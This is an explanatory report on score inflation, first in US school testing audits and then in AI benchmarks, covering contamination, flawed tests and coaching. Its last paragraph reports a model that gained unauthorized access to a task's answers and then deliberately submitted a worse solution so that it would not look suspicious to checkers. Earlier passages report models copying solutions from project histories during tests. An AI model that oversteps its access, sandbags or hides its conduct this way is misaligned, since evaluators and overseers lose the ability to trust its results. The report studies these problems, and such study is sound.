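If officials start auditing in the first year, nobody yet knows which patterns will recur or which ones teachers will exploit, so the audit questions may miss much of the inflation. If officials wait until the third year, they can see the patterns but have lost their uninflated baseline, because coaching may already have distorted the repeated questions that link one year's scale to the next. They could recover a baseline by giving both kinds of question to students in another state who have not prepared for the test, but schools there would have little reason to cooperate and their students little reason to try. Without a baseline, a late audit can show where inflation is worst and how much it grows from then on, but not how large it already was.

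Koretz and Barron had tried something similar with Kentucky's test in 1998, though without purpose-made audit questions. They compared questions the state had reused with new ones. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, the new questions were somewhat harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools whose scores had risen fastest. They found no such pattern in reading. Koretz and Béguin think this method probably understated score inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones and some of the coaching would have worked on both.

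### The New York pilots

Eighth-grade gains on New York's state tests had so clearly exceeded those on NAEP that the state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents publicly called the results misleading. They promised to make the tests less predictable and agreed to research on inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes three pilots that followed, using the mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8. Other evidence had already shown that scores were inflated, so the pilots tested whether audit questions could detect the inflation.

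One pilot put six audit questions into each of the short trial tests that the state gave to small samples of students. Another put up to four into each version of the real test. Most of these questions came from NAEP, the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania state tests, and an international test. The remaining pilot used as its audit the questions on previously untested standards that New York added when it lengthened its tests in 2011. The state's contractor had chosen those questions without the researchers' advice.

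None of the pilots had an uninflated baseline, so the researchers tested whether the gap between scores on routine and audit questions was larger for some students than for others. They were most interested in students who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before, because teachers had most to gain by coaching them. If, for example, these students answered 70 per cent of routine questions and 50 per cent of audit questions correctly, while other students answered 75 and 63 per cent, the gaps would be 20 and 12 points. The 12-point gap might only mean that the audit questions are harder, but the extra 8 points would suggest more inflation among the students just below the mark.

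In grade 4, the gap was larger for students just below the mark in all seven comparisons reliable enough to use, and each result was statistically significant. Poor students also tended to have a larger gap, but less consistently. In grade 7, most sets of audit questions were hardly more difficult than the routine ones, which suggests that they were not working as audits. Several grade 8 questions did so badly in the small pilot that the researchers replaced them.

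The 2011 questions on newly tested standards worked as expected in two of the three grades, though only weakly in one, and gave no useful information in the third. That failure may be encouraging, because Koretz and colleagues suspect that the state had made the routine questions in that grade less predictable too, which would have left little difference for the audit questions to detect. Students in that grade found the whole test harder than in earlier years, and those who did well on the routine questions also did well on the audit questions.

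Several features of the pilots made inflation hard to detect, and the researchers call these biases conservative because they favour a finding of no inflation. The audit sections were very short, so students' scores on them depended heavily on luck. Subtracting one score from another makes this worse. Suppose the routine questions have a reliability of 0.9 and the audit questions 0.5, and that the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.65. The reliability of the gap between them is then:

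((0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.14

Only five of the eight question sets in grade 4, and two in the higher grades, reached even 0.10. The researchers also kept many audit questions very close to routine ones so that only coaching would explain a difference, but coached students may have coped with such small changes. Students who sat the separate trial tests may also not have tried very hard.

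Another bias could exaggerate the inflation. When one set of questions is harder than another, the gap in scores is usually largest for students in the middle, because the strongest can answer both sets and the weakest can answer neither. Students just below the pass mark might therefore show a larger gap without any coaching. The grade 4 results are a promising sign that audit questions can detect inflation, but a state could not yet use these questions to measure inflation at a particular school.

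### Separate tests for students and teachers

Neal doubts that any single test can be used both to track achievement and to reward teachers, so he proposes two. One would be an ordinary test whose scores can be compared from year to year, and no teacher's pay or job would depend on it. The other would be used only to reward teachers. Its writers would vary the content and format every year, without repeating questions or trying them out beforehand, which would make coaching and narrow reallocation much less effective.

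Without questions of known difficulty, the test used to evaluate teachers could not show whether students were improving, since higher marks might only reflect easier questions. But officials can still rank students within a given year, because all of that year's students answer the same questions.

"Pay for percentile", a scheme that Gadi Barlevy and Neal published in 2012, requires only rankings of students. Officials group students with similar earlier scores, then rank the students within each group by their results at the end of the year. A teacher's rating is the average percentile rank of their students. If three students do better than 80, 55 and 45 per cent of their groups, their teacher's rating is 60. A harder test lowers everyone's marks but need not change the ratings. Teachers also have no special reason to concentrate on students near a pass mark, because any student's rise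 in the ranking improves the rating. But one teacher's rating can rise only if another's falls, so competing teachers have a reason not to help each other.

The successful Rwandan trial of teacher bonuses used rankings of this kind. It compared bonuses with fixed pay but did not compare predictable tests with unpredictable ones, so it supports Neal's payment rule but not the rest of his plan. When Koretz reviewed the field in early 2015, he knew of no trial of the plan, though one was under discussion.

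Koretz has several doubts about using separate tests to judge students and teachers. Two tests would take roughly twice as much time, and students might not try hard on one that mattered only to their teachers. The ordinary test could also become a high-stakes one without any official decision, as happened in the 1991 district. And the two tests would have to cover similar material, since few people would accept a system that judged students on one curriculum and teachers on another. But separating the tests would be less useful the more alike they were.

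He suggests that a single exam might be used to score both students and schools. Many states already give every student a common set of questions, plus others that vary by student. A state could score students on the common questions and schools on the varied ones, and let the writers of the varied questions ignore some of the usual constraints.

Eric Hanushek has proposed that a state could publish a bank of questions so large and varied that preparing for the test would mean learning the subject. Neal thinks teachers would soon work out the patterns if question writers followed the usual guidelines and kept only questions that performed well in trials. Dropping those controls, in Neal's view, would make coaching harder but leave the scores useful for little except ranking.

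With any of these designs, schools' results would probably vary more from year to year, because new questions happen to suit some schools' lessons better than others'. Koretz thinks this may be unavoidable if inflation is to be reduced. In his view, the stability of current scores is partly an illusion, since it comes from testing the same inadequate sample of knowledge every year.

### What protects NAEP

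NAEP avoids most of these problems because nobody uses it to judge individual schools. It publishes no results for individual students or schools, so a teacher would gain very little by coaching a class. It tests only a sample of students, and each student answers one of many booklets, which contains a small part of a large pool of questions. If a pool of 150 questions were spread across booklets of 30, a teacher preparing a class would have to cover all 150, which would come closer to teaching the subject. Outside staff run the sessions, so teachers have little chance to see the questions or help with the answers. NAEP can therefore reuse questions to compare years with much less risk than a state would face.

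A state could pay to use booklets and outside staff as NAEP does, but it would have to give up school accountability if it stopped publishing school results. Even NAEP, which Ho and Polikoff call "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", faces some pressure because state leaders care how their states compare.

Results from so many questions are also hard to report. When NAEP began in 1969, it published the percentage of students who answered particular questions correctly, not overall scores. The reports were unwieldy, and readers found it hard to see whether students were making progress.

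### Broader tests and stricter security

A state can also cover more topics on its own test and ask about them in more ways. Koretz compares geometry questions from Massachusetts and Singapore. Until 2011, the Massachusetts standards let tenth graders see the formula for the volume of a box, and the questions usually described a completely full box, so students needed only to put numbers into the formula. Sixth graders in Singapore had to remember the formula and use it to compare partly filled containers of different sizes. The Massachusetts questions are fair if the goal is only to test whether students can use a formula, but they provide little evidence of practical problem-solving.

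Broader tests cost more to write and mark. In the 1990s, the New Standards Project, which at its peak involved 17 states and six city districts, tried to build tests around demanding practical tasks. Ho and Polikoff report that the project apparently underestimated the time and money needed to make such tasks reliable enough for accountability, and that some states resisted standards they had not written themselves. More ambitious tasks also do not prevent inflation by themselves, as Kentucky's inflated scores on written and practical work showed.

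Computer-based tests make some kinds of cheating harder, since staff have no paper answer sheets to alter, but they do not prevent coaching. Neal describes the American exam for certified public accountants, which moved to computers in 2004 and included simulations and written answers. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40 per cent in 2005 to more than 50 per cent in 2010. In 2011 the section's format changed, with little change in content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth.

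Neal attributes the change to preparation companies, which had taught candidates to handle the old format. The new format may also have confused people who knew the material, and the best-prepared candidates may have hurried to take the old version. But if familiarity with the format explains most of the change, it affected who passed even though the test used sophisticated computer-based questions.

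Outside supervision and central marking have a better record against outright cheating, as Atlanta and the Regents exams showed. They cannot stop teachers from inflating scores within the rules by planning lessons around past papers.

### Easing the pressure

Officials can also change what they demand of schools. Ho and Polikoff endorse the education scholar Richard Elmore's principle that officials should have evidence that a goal is achievable before they hold schools to it. The No Child Left Behind Act's target of 100 per cent proficiency did not meet this standard, but the law let a school that missed its yearly target pass if it reduced the number of students below proficiency by a tenth. A school with 100 students, 50 of them proficient, needed five more proficient students to pass, even if the official target was 75 per cent. California also allowed for statistical error, so the same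 school there needed only two more. Two-thirds of California's schools used the reduction rule to meet at least one target in 2011.

Under the federal waivers that began that year, states could aim instead to halve, within six years, the share of students who were not proficient. Such targets should weaken the motive for the kind of cheating that investigators found in Atlanta. But they leave the test as predictable as before, and a school that needs only two more passes has a strong reason to look for two students just below the passing score.

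Another approach is to judge schools by several measures, so that less depends on each one. Only five states used test scores alone to identify their weakest schools under the waivers, and the 2015 law requires every state to include something else. Pass rates still dominated the ratings in nearly all states during the waiver period, though. About half the states added a measure of students' growth, which is fairer to schools whose students start far behind. But if the growth figures come from the same inflated test, they will be inflated too. Some states gave schools half a point for each student at the "basic" level and a full point for each proficient one, which at least rewarded schools for getting students past two cutoffs instead of one.

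Koretz and Béguin mention school inspectors as a further source of evidence. An inspector can notice that a class spends its mornings on practice papers, which a test score will not reveal. But Neal cites considerable evidence that people who rate workers tend to be lenient or to favour some of them. He would make inspectors rank schools against each other, so that they could not call every school above average. Some school would then have to come last, even if all of them were good.

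### Why few school systems adopted audits

Officials who could order an audit usually have good reasons not to. Koretz points out that everyone in the system, from classroom teachers to state superintendents, benefits when scores rise as far and as fast as possible. An audit can support a reported gain or cast doubt on it but can't increase it, so an official who pays for one takes a political risk for little obvious reward.

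Researchers have trouble doing this work without official help. Koretz writes that at least three states refused to give him data and told him explicitly that they were worried about unwanted findings. A fourth state gave one of his students the same response. By early 2015, he knew of only four pilots of audit questions, and he was responsible for all of them.

Research on score inflation has also received little money. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* lists a federal grant to Harvard of about $1.56 million between 2011 and 2016 for this research, including the audit work. The two groups of states that were writing Common Core tests had received $330 million, over 200 times as much.

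Officials have not always made much use of NAEP as an audit of state tests. Around the time No Child Left Behind became law, a panel set up by NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test, since the two tests could differ in format and difficulty. That rule would have confirmed the Texas reading gains of the 1990s, even though more than half of those gains did not carry over to NAEP. Koretz and Béguin object that format is usually irrelevant to what people want to know about students, so a gain that depends on format is a reason for doubt.

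New York acted after outsiders had made its problems hard to ignore. The contrast with NAEP preceded its audit pilots, and Andrews reports that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, based on the researchers' analysis, led to the reform of Regents marking. Koretz and Béguin conclude that audits will need either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in higher scores. Koretz also suggests that the testing profession could put pressure on states by adding checks for inflation to its standards, since states often defend their tests, politically and in court, by saying that they meet those standards.

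## What happens when AI models are tested on fresh questions

People compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks depend on the same kind of inference as school tests. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually agree to treat the tasks as representing some wider ability.

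Developers train language models on text that comes largely from the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in that training data. A contaminated model may answer a question by recalling it, like a pupil who has already seen the exam paper. Developers often delete training text that closely matches a benchmark, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the answers.

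The closest AI counterpart to an audit test is a set of new questions written to resemble the old ones. Researchers give both sets to the same model and measure how far its score falls on the new one. A drop can have causes other than memorized answers, and each possible cause calls for a different check.

| Possible reason for a drop | Useful check |
|---|---|
| The model has memorized old answers | See whether it can reproduce questions nobody has shown it |
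| Training has fitted it to the old format | Keep the content and change the style |
| The new questions are harder | Test people, or models too old to have seen either set |
| The scoring rejects correct answers | Ask experts to mark the answers again |

### Rebuilding ImageNet

An influential early re-test involved programs that recognize objects in photographs. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade to raise accuracy on the same ImageNet test images. They did not normally train their programs on those images, but they kept the designs that scored best on them. This selection could have favoured designs that happened to suit those pictures.

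For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the process used to create the original. They collected photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object. They mixed in some of the original test images to see how often workers selected those, then chose new images with similar selection rates.

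Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures, it fell by 3 to 15 points. The rankings hardly changed, and the top ImageNet program still came third on the new images, although its accuracy dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let A be the accuracy a program would have on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones, and B its accuracy on an unlimited supply like the new ones. Then:

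old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

The first part is the effect of adapting programs to the old test images, the second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is luck. With 10,000 images, luck should account for no more than about one point.

The newest programs lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If adaptation had caused most of the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. AlexNet, an early program, scored 56.5 per cent on the old images and 44.0 on the new ones. From AlexNet to the top program, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one, so by the standard used for school tests, the whole gain carried over. Adaptation could still have inflated every program's old score by about the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

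The new images were probably a little harder. On the set that the researchers had matched most closely to the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they instead chose the images that workers had selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher. All the images were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, but choosing different ones moved average accuracy by about 14 points. Scores can therefore drop sharply on a re-test even when its makers have tried hard to match the original's difficulty.

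### New grade-school problems

Contamination became a bigger worry once developers began training language models on text from across the internet. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of arithmetic word problems, such as working out how many pages someone writes in a year. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from AI. The new problems matched GSM8K's in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

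They also compared the new problems with the old in ways that the ImageNet researchers had not. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models were released before GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, and they did about equally well on both sets. The new problems are therefore unlikely to have been much harder.

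The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Because the drops differed, models with similar scores on the old problems could be several points apart on the new ones. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems.

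Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems tended to have larger score drops, which suggests they had partly memorized those problems. This tendency accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, so other causes, such as training on similar problems, may also have contributed.

Even the inflated scores reflected some real ability. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, a model can be contaminated without its score being heavily inflated.

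### Do rankings survive contamination?

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, education researchers Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the rankings of 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K, with their rankings on paraphrases of those questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly generated questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

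To check that their method could detect contamination, they also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after allowing for the same difference in a clean model. The most heavily contaminated model fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when the questions were reworded. The method did not flag models trained only on legitimate practice questions.

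A model's drop in score on paraphrased questions can overstate the effect of contamination unless the drop for clean models is subtracted. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a passage, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases, because the new wording made the questions harder. If another model did 25 points worse, contamination could explain only about 4 of those points.

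Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores without changing rankings much, because most models benefit by a similar amount. Their evidence is better for the rankings than for the scores, since their method cannot detect contamination that affects every model equally. The models they tested are also several generations old. A developer could also defeat the paraphrase test by training on paraphrases, although comparing results with those on newly generated questions did identify the models that researchers had contaminated this way.

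More recent models may differ more in how contaminated they are. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which are language models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. When researchers gave such a model a few solved examples and a test question, it sometimes answered and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and copied a spelling mistake. This is very strong evidence of contamination, because the input did not contain those questions.

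The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for reproduced questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but this calculation probably exaggerates its inflation, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. ERNIE reproduced 80.1 per cent of the GSM8K questions, and its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 when it got no credit for them. The other questions made up 19.9 per cent of the test, so it answered about 86 per cent of them correctly (17.2 ÷ 19.9), compared with 92 per cent of those it reproduced. The inflation may be larger than this six-point difference suggests, since the model may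 have seen the other questions too. Matched new questions would give a better estimate.

Song and colleagues tried to detect contamination without writing new questions. They compare the current use of benchmarks to exam-oriented schooling, in which success in a particular exam format is treated as general ability. In one condition of their experiment, one copy of a model relayed a multiple-choice question as fully as it could, and a second copy answered from that message alone. In the other, between one and nine copies each deleted information, reworded the question and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from their combined messages.

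Ten of the 12 models scored higher with eight damaged versions of a question than with the one faithful version, although damaging a question should not make it easier. With nine versions, 180 answers across all the models changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong. Song and colleagues think the fragments triggered recall of questions from the models' training.

This result is weak evidence of contamination, though. Several damaged versions of a question may together contain everything that any one of them leaves out, and reading a question in many forms may help a model understand it. The experiment also used only 100 questions from a public benchmark. If the same thing happened with newly written questions, memory could not explain it.

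### The retirement of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a program and a description of a fault, and has to correct the code. Automatic tests hidden from the model then check whether the correction works. The benchmark became a standard way for AI developers to show progress in programming.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the hidden tests depended on details that the problem description left out, such as the name of a new function, so they rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for features that the description didn't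 mention.

Those flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so real improvement could raise it only slightly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by a research group that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed", although the group had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors.

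OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a particular name that the description did not give. The model's written reasoning mentioned when the real project had introduced that setting. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

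Contamination makes scores too high, and faulty tests make them too low. The two can interact, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject any other. OpenAI's audit does not show how inflated any model's score was, because OpenAI did not write fresh versions of the problems. But the audit does give good reason to distrust small differences between scores near the top.

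OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken. A model that scores 80 per cent must therefore have passed some of the broken problems. It could have passed them without having memorised the answers, since some of the tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work.

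Some models had also found the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories. A model can do this without any contamination, and better supervision can prevent it. For example, when Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

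A re-test from November 2026 comes closer to an audit of coding scores. It used MaxxBench, which takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and changes their requirements or starting code, with new hidden tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

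The altered tasks keep most of the original content, so omitted topics cannot explain these drops. The models' familiarity with the original tasks is a likely cause, but a changed requirement can also make a task harder. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both versions to programmers who had seen neither, much as Zhang and colleagues timed people on old and new arithmetic problems.

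The same researchers also looked for more direct signs of memory in Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in another benchmark asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests required. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned unstated rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a knowledgeable model might guess some of the rules, since vocal ranges are fairly conventional. But guessing would not easily explain why the model listed the ranges among its instructions.

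### Unpublished physics problems

Strong models can also do extremely well on questions that nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers, so that anyone solving it would have to understand and adapt the original calculation. The answers were numbers that a model could hardly guess.

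The researchers tested five AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. These agents could write and run programs, and each attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
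| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. With web search, it failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved that problem either. The researchers initially marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right.

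Removing web search had little effect, which suggests that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. A physicist who remembers a published formula still has to apply it to a new problem, so this is not contamination in the usual sense. But some of the experts used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that a few answers leaked. They also warn that running each agent only once leaves some statistical uncertainty, though a few more or fewer correct answers would not change the overall result for the best agents.

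TheoPhysEval has no older set of matched questions, so it cannot show whether scores on other physics benchmarks are inflated. It shows that the best agents can solve difficult new problems. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of physics problem more directly. Five models scored 49 to 68 per cent on deriving published results, and 19 to 74 per cent on working out what followed from changed conditions. The best score was higher on the changed problems, but the two sets contain different problems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

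Other physics benchmarks had made AI look much worse, largely because of errors in the benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On one benchmark, the scoring program had given no credit for P ÷ (3√6) because the official answer was P√6 ÷ 18, which is the same quantity. For the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the scoring or the question in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four.

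After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. But the experts had also cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. The model averaged about 96 correct answers before the review and 91 after it, so the score rose because the experts removed questions. Removing them is reasonable if they were flawed, but it makes the new score depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

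Better marking made a large difference on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3 per cent on 70 problems. When physicists worked out their own solutions to 56 of them and marked the model's answers against these, it scored 82.6 per cent, before any questions were repaired. If someone had used the published score to audit a high score on another physics test, most of the gap would have looked like score inflation when it actually came from CritPt's marking.

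Unsolved problems are the hardest questions to contaminate, because there is no answer to leak. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. Memorized answers cannot explain these results, but the results don't give a success rate, because people hear much more about the problems that AI solves than about those it tries and fails to solve.

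### Why a small drop is not enough

New questions that closely resemble the old ones leave out the same material, as the parallel form did in the 1991 district study. A model could score as well on new arithmetic problems as on old ones and still be poor at mathematics that neither set covers.

Suppose a job has four equally important parts and a benchmark covers only one of them. A model scores 98 per cent on both the benchmark and a fresh version of it, but would score only 50 per cent on each of the other three parts. Its score across the whole job would be 62 per cent. The re-test would correctly show no sign of memorized answers, but the benchmark score would still overstate the model's performance on the whole job by 36 percentage points.

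Software benchmarks usually leave out much of the work involved in fixing a bug. OpenAI points out that the original bugs and fixes often came from long discussions between a project's maintainers and contributors. SWE-bench turns each one into a single task with a fixed description and automatic tests. A fresh set of such tasks would test whether models can solve new isolated problems, but not how well they find out what users want or decide which bug to fix first.

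Theoretical physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions to ask and turn those questions into calculations. TheoPhysEval starts after this work is done, with calculations whose answers a computer can check. Chandra and colleagues find current agents less capable at the earlier stages. They say agents are not good at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher might. Agents asked to suggest new problems tend to concentrate on details that physicists find dull. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences. A benchmark for this part of the work would be hard to build, because research questions cannot be graded against an answer key.

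## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

Re-testing a model can show that its score is inflated, but not which decisions inflated it. Education researchers have studied such decisions in schools for decades, and their findings could help explain what AI developers do, if developers resemble teachers in the relevant ways. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) likens training for benchmarks to coaching and teaching to the test, but offers no data. The table compares schools and developers by mechanism.

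| Mechanism | In schools | Among AI developers | Support for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Officials and newspapers judge schools by scores | Customers compare models by scores | AI evidence, but nobody has measured how strong the pressure is |
| Omitted content | Tests skip parts of a subject | Benchmarks barely cover some large fields of work | AI evidence |
| Reallocation | Teachers move time to tested topics | Developers can move training towards tested skills | One small experiment, otherwise analogy |
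| Coaching | Pupils practise the usual question styles | Models train on tasks like the benchmark's | AI evidence, but with other possible causes |
| Cheating | Staff alter answers | Developers swap models, and models exploit the scoring | AI evidence from individual cases |
| Choice of results | Schools leave out weak pupils | Developers publish the best of many results | AI evidence |
| Audit | NAEP covers every state | No single audit covers every model | Analogy only |

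### Pressure and omitted content

No law penalizes a developer for a low benchmark score, so the pressure is mainly commercial. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that developers promote new models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI. This pressure is closer to that of the newspaper rankings of the 1980s than to Chicago's threat to dismiss staff. Unlike schools, which had to take the test their state or district chose, a developer can ignore a benchmark on which its models do badly.

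Benchmarks for AI agents leave out much of the work people do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 of these benchmarks to a US government list of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of American workers. The researchers estimate that managers do 88 per cent of their work digitally, but only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70 and 0.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check, much as test-makers favour material that is easy to write questions for.

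Employment shares are only a rough guide to how much each field should count, since better software can help people in many other jobs. Benchmark developers often don't state what should count at all. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a review of more than 400 benchmarks in which about half the papers did not clearly define what they meant to measure. Critics can compare a state test with the state's standards to see what it omits, but they can't do this for a benchmark without a definition.

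Omissions from a test may also matter more for models than for pupils. A short mathematics test works for people partly because someone who can solve hard equations can usually add fractions too. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that test questions may not relate to underlying abilities in the same way in language models, so a score that predicts how a person will do elsewhere may predict much less about a model.

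### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

The best experimental evidence on reallocation comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model on the same budget. Arena conversations made up 0 per cent of the training examples for the first copy, 30 per cent for the second and 70 per cent for the third. Each copy then answered 500 other Arena questions, and an AI judge compared its answers with a rival model's.

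| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the rival on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice academic test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain on Arena questions did not carry over to MMLU, but MMLU is a poor audit test for score inflation here because it measures academic knowledge, while the Arena measures how well people like a model's answers. The third copy may really have become better at conversation. A fairer check would have used open-ended questions from another source, with people judging the answers. The experiment also shows only what developers could achieve by shifting their training in this way, not how often they do so.

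Coaching depends on predictable questions, and even on the Arena, where the public writes the questions, some were predictable. Of the questions that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent were repeated word for word in January. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also lists the risk that some models have adapted to the formats and topics popular on the site. In the re-tests of coding models, scores fell when researchers altered familiar tasks. Coaching would produce such a drop, but the altered tasks may also have been harder.

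A model can be coached for markers as well as for questions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin give the example of a model that learns to write "I may be wrong" without getting any better at judging when it is wrong. As in schools, though, some familiarity with the format makes scores more accurate. Bean and colleagues note that a model can seem to lack skills it has if it struggles to produce the data format a benchmark requires.

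Most of the evidence of cheating by developers comes from individual cases. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results for the company's Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not a neutral witness, because he was launching a startup to develop an alternative to large language models.

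Models can also cheat without help from the developer. The school cases offer no close parallel, because adults did most of the cheating there. Anthropic has described a version of its Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

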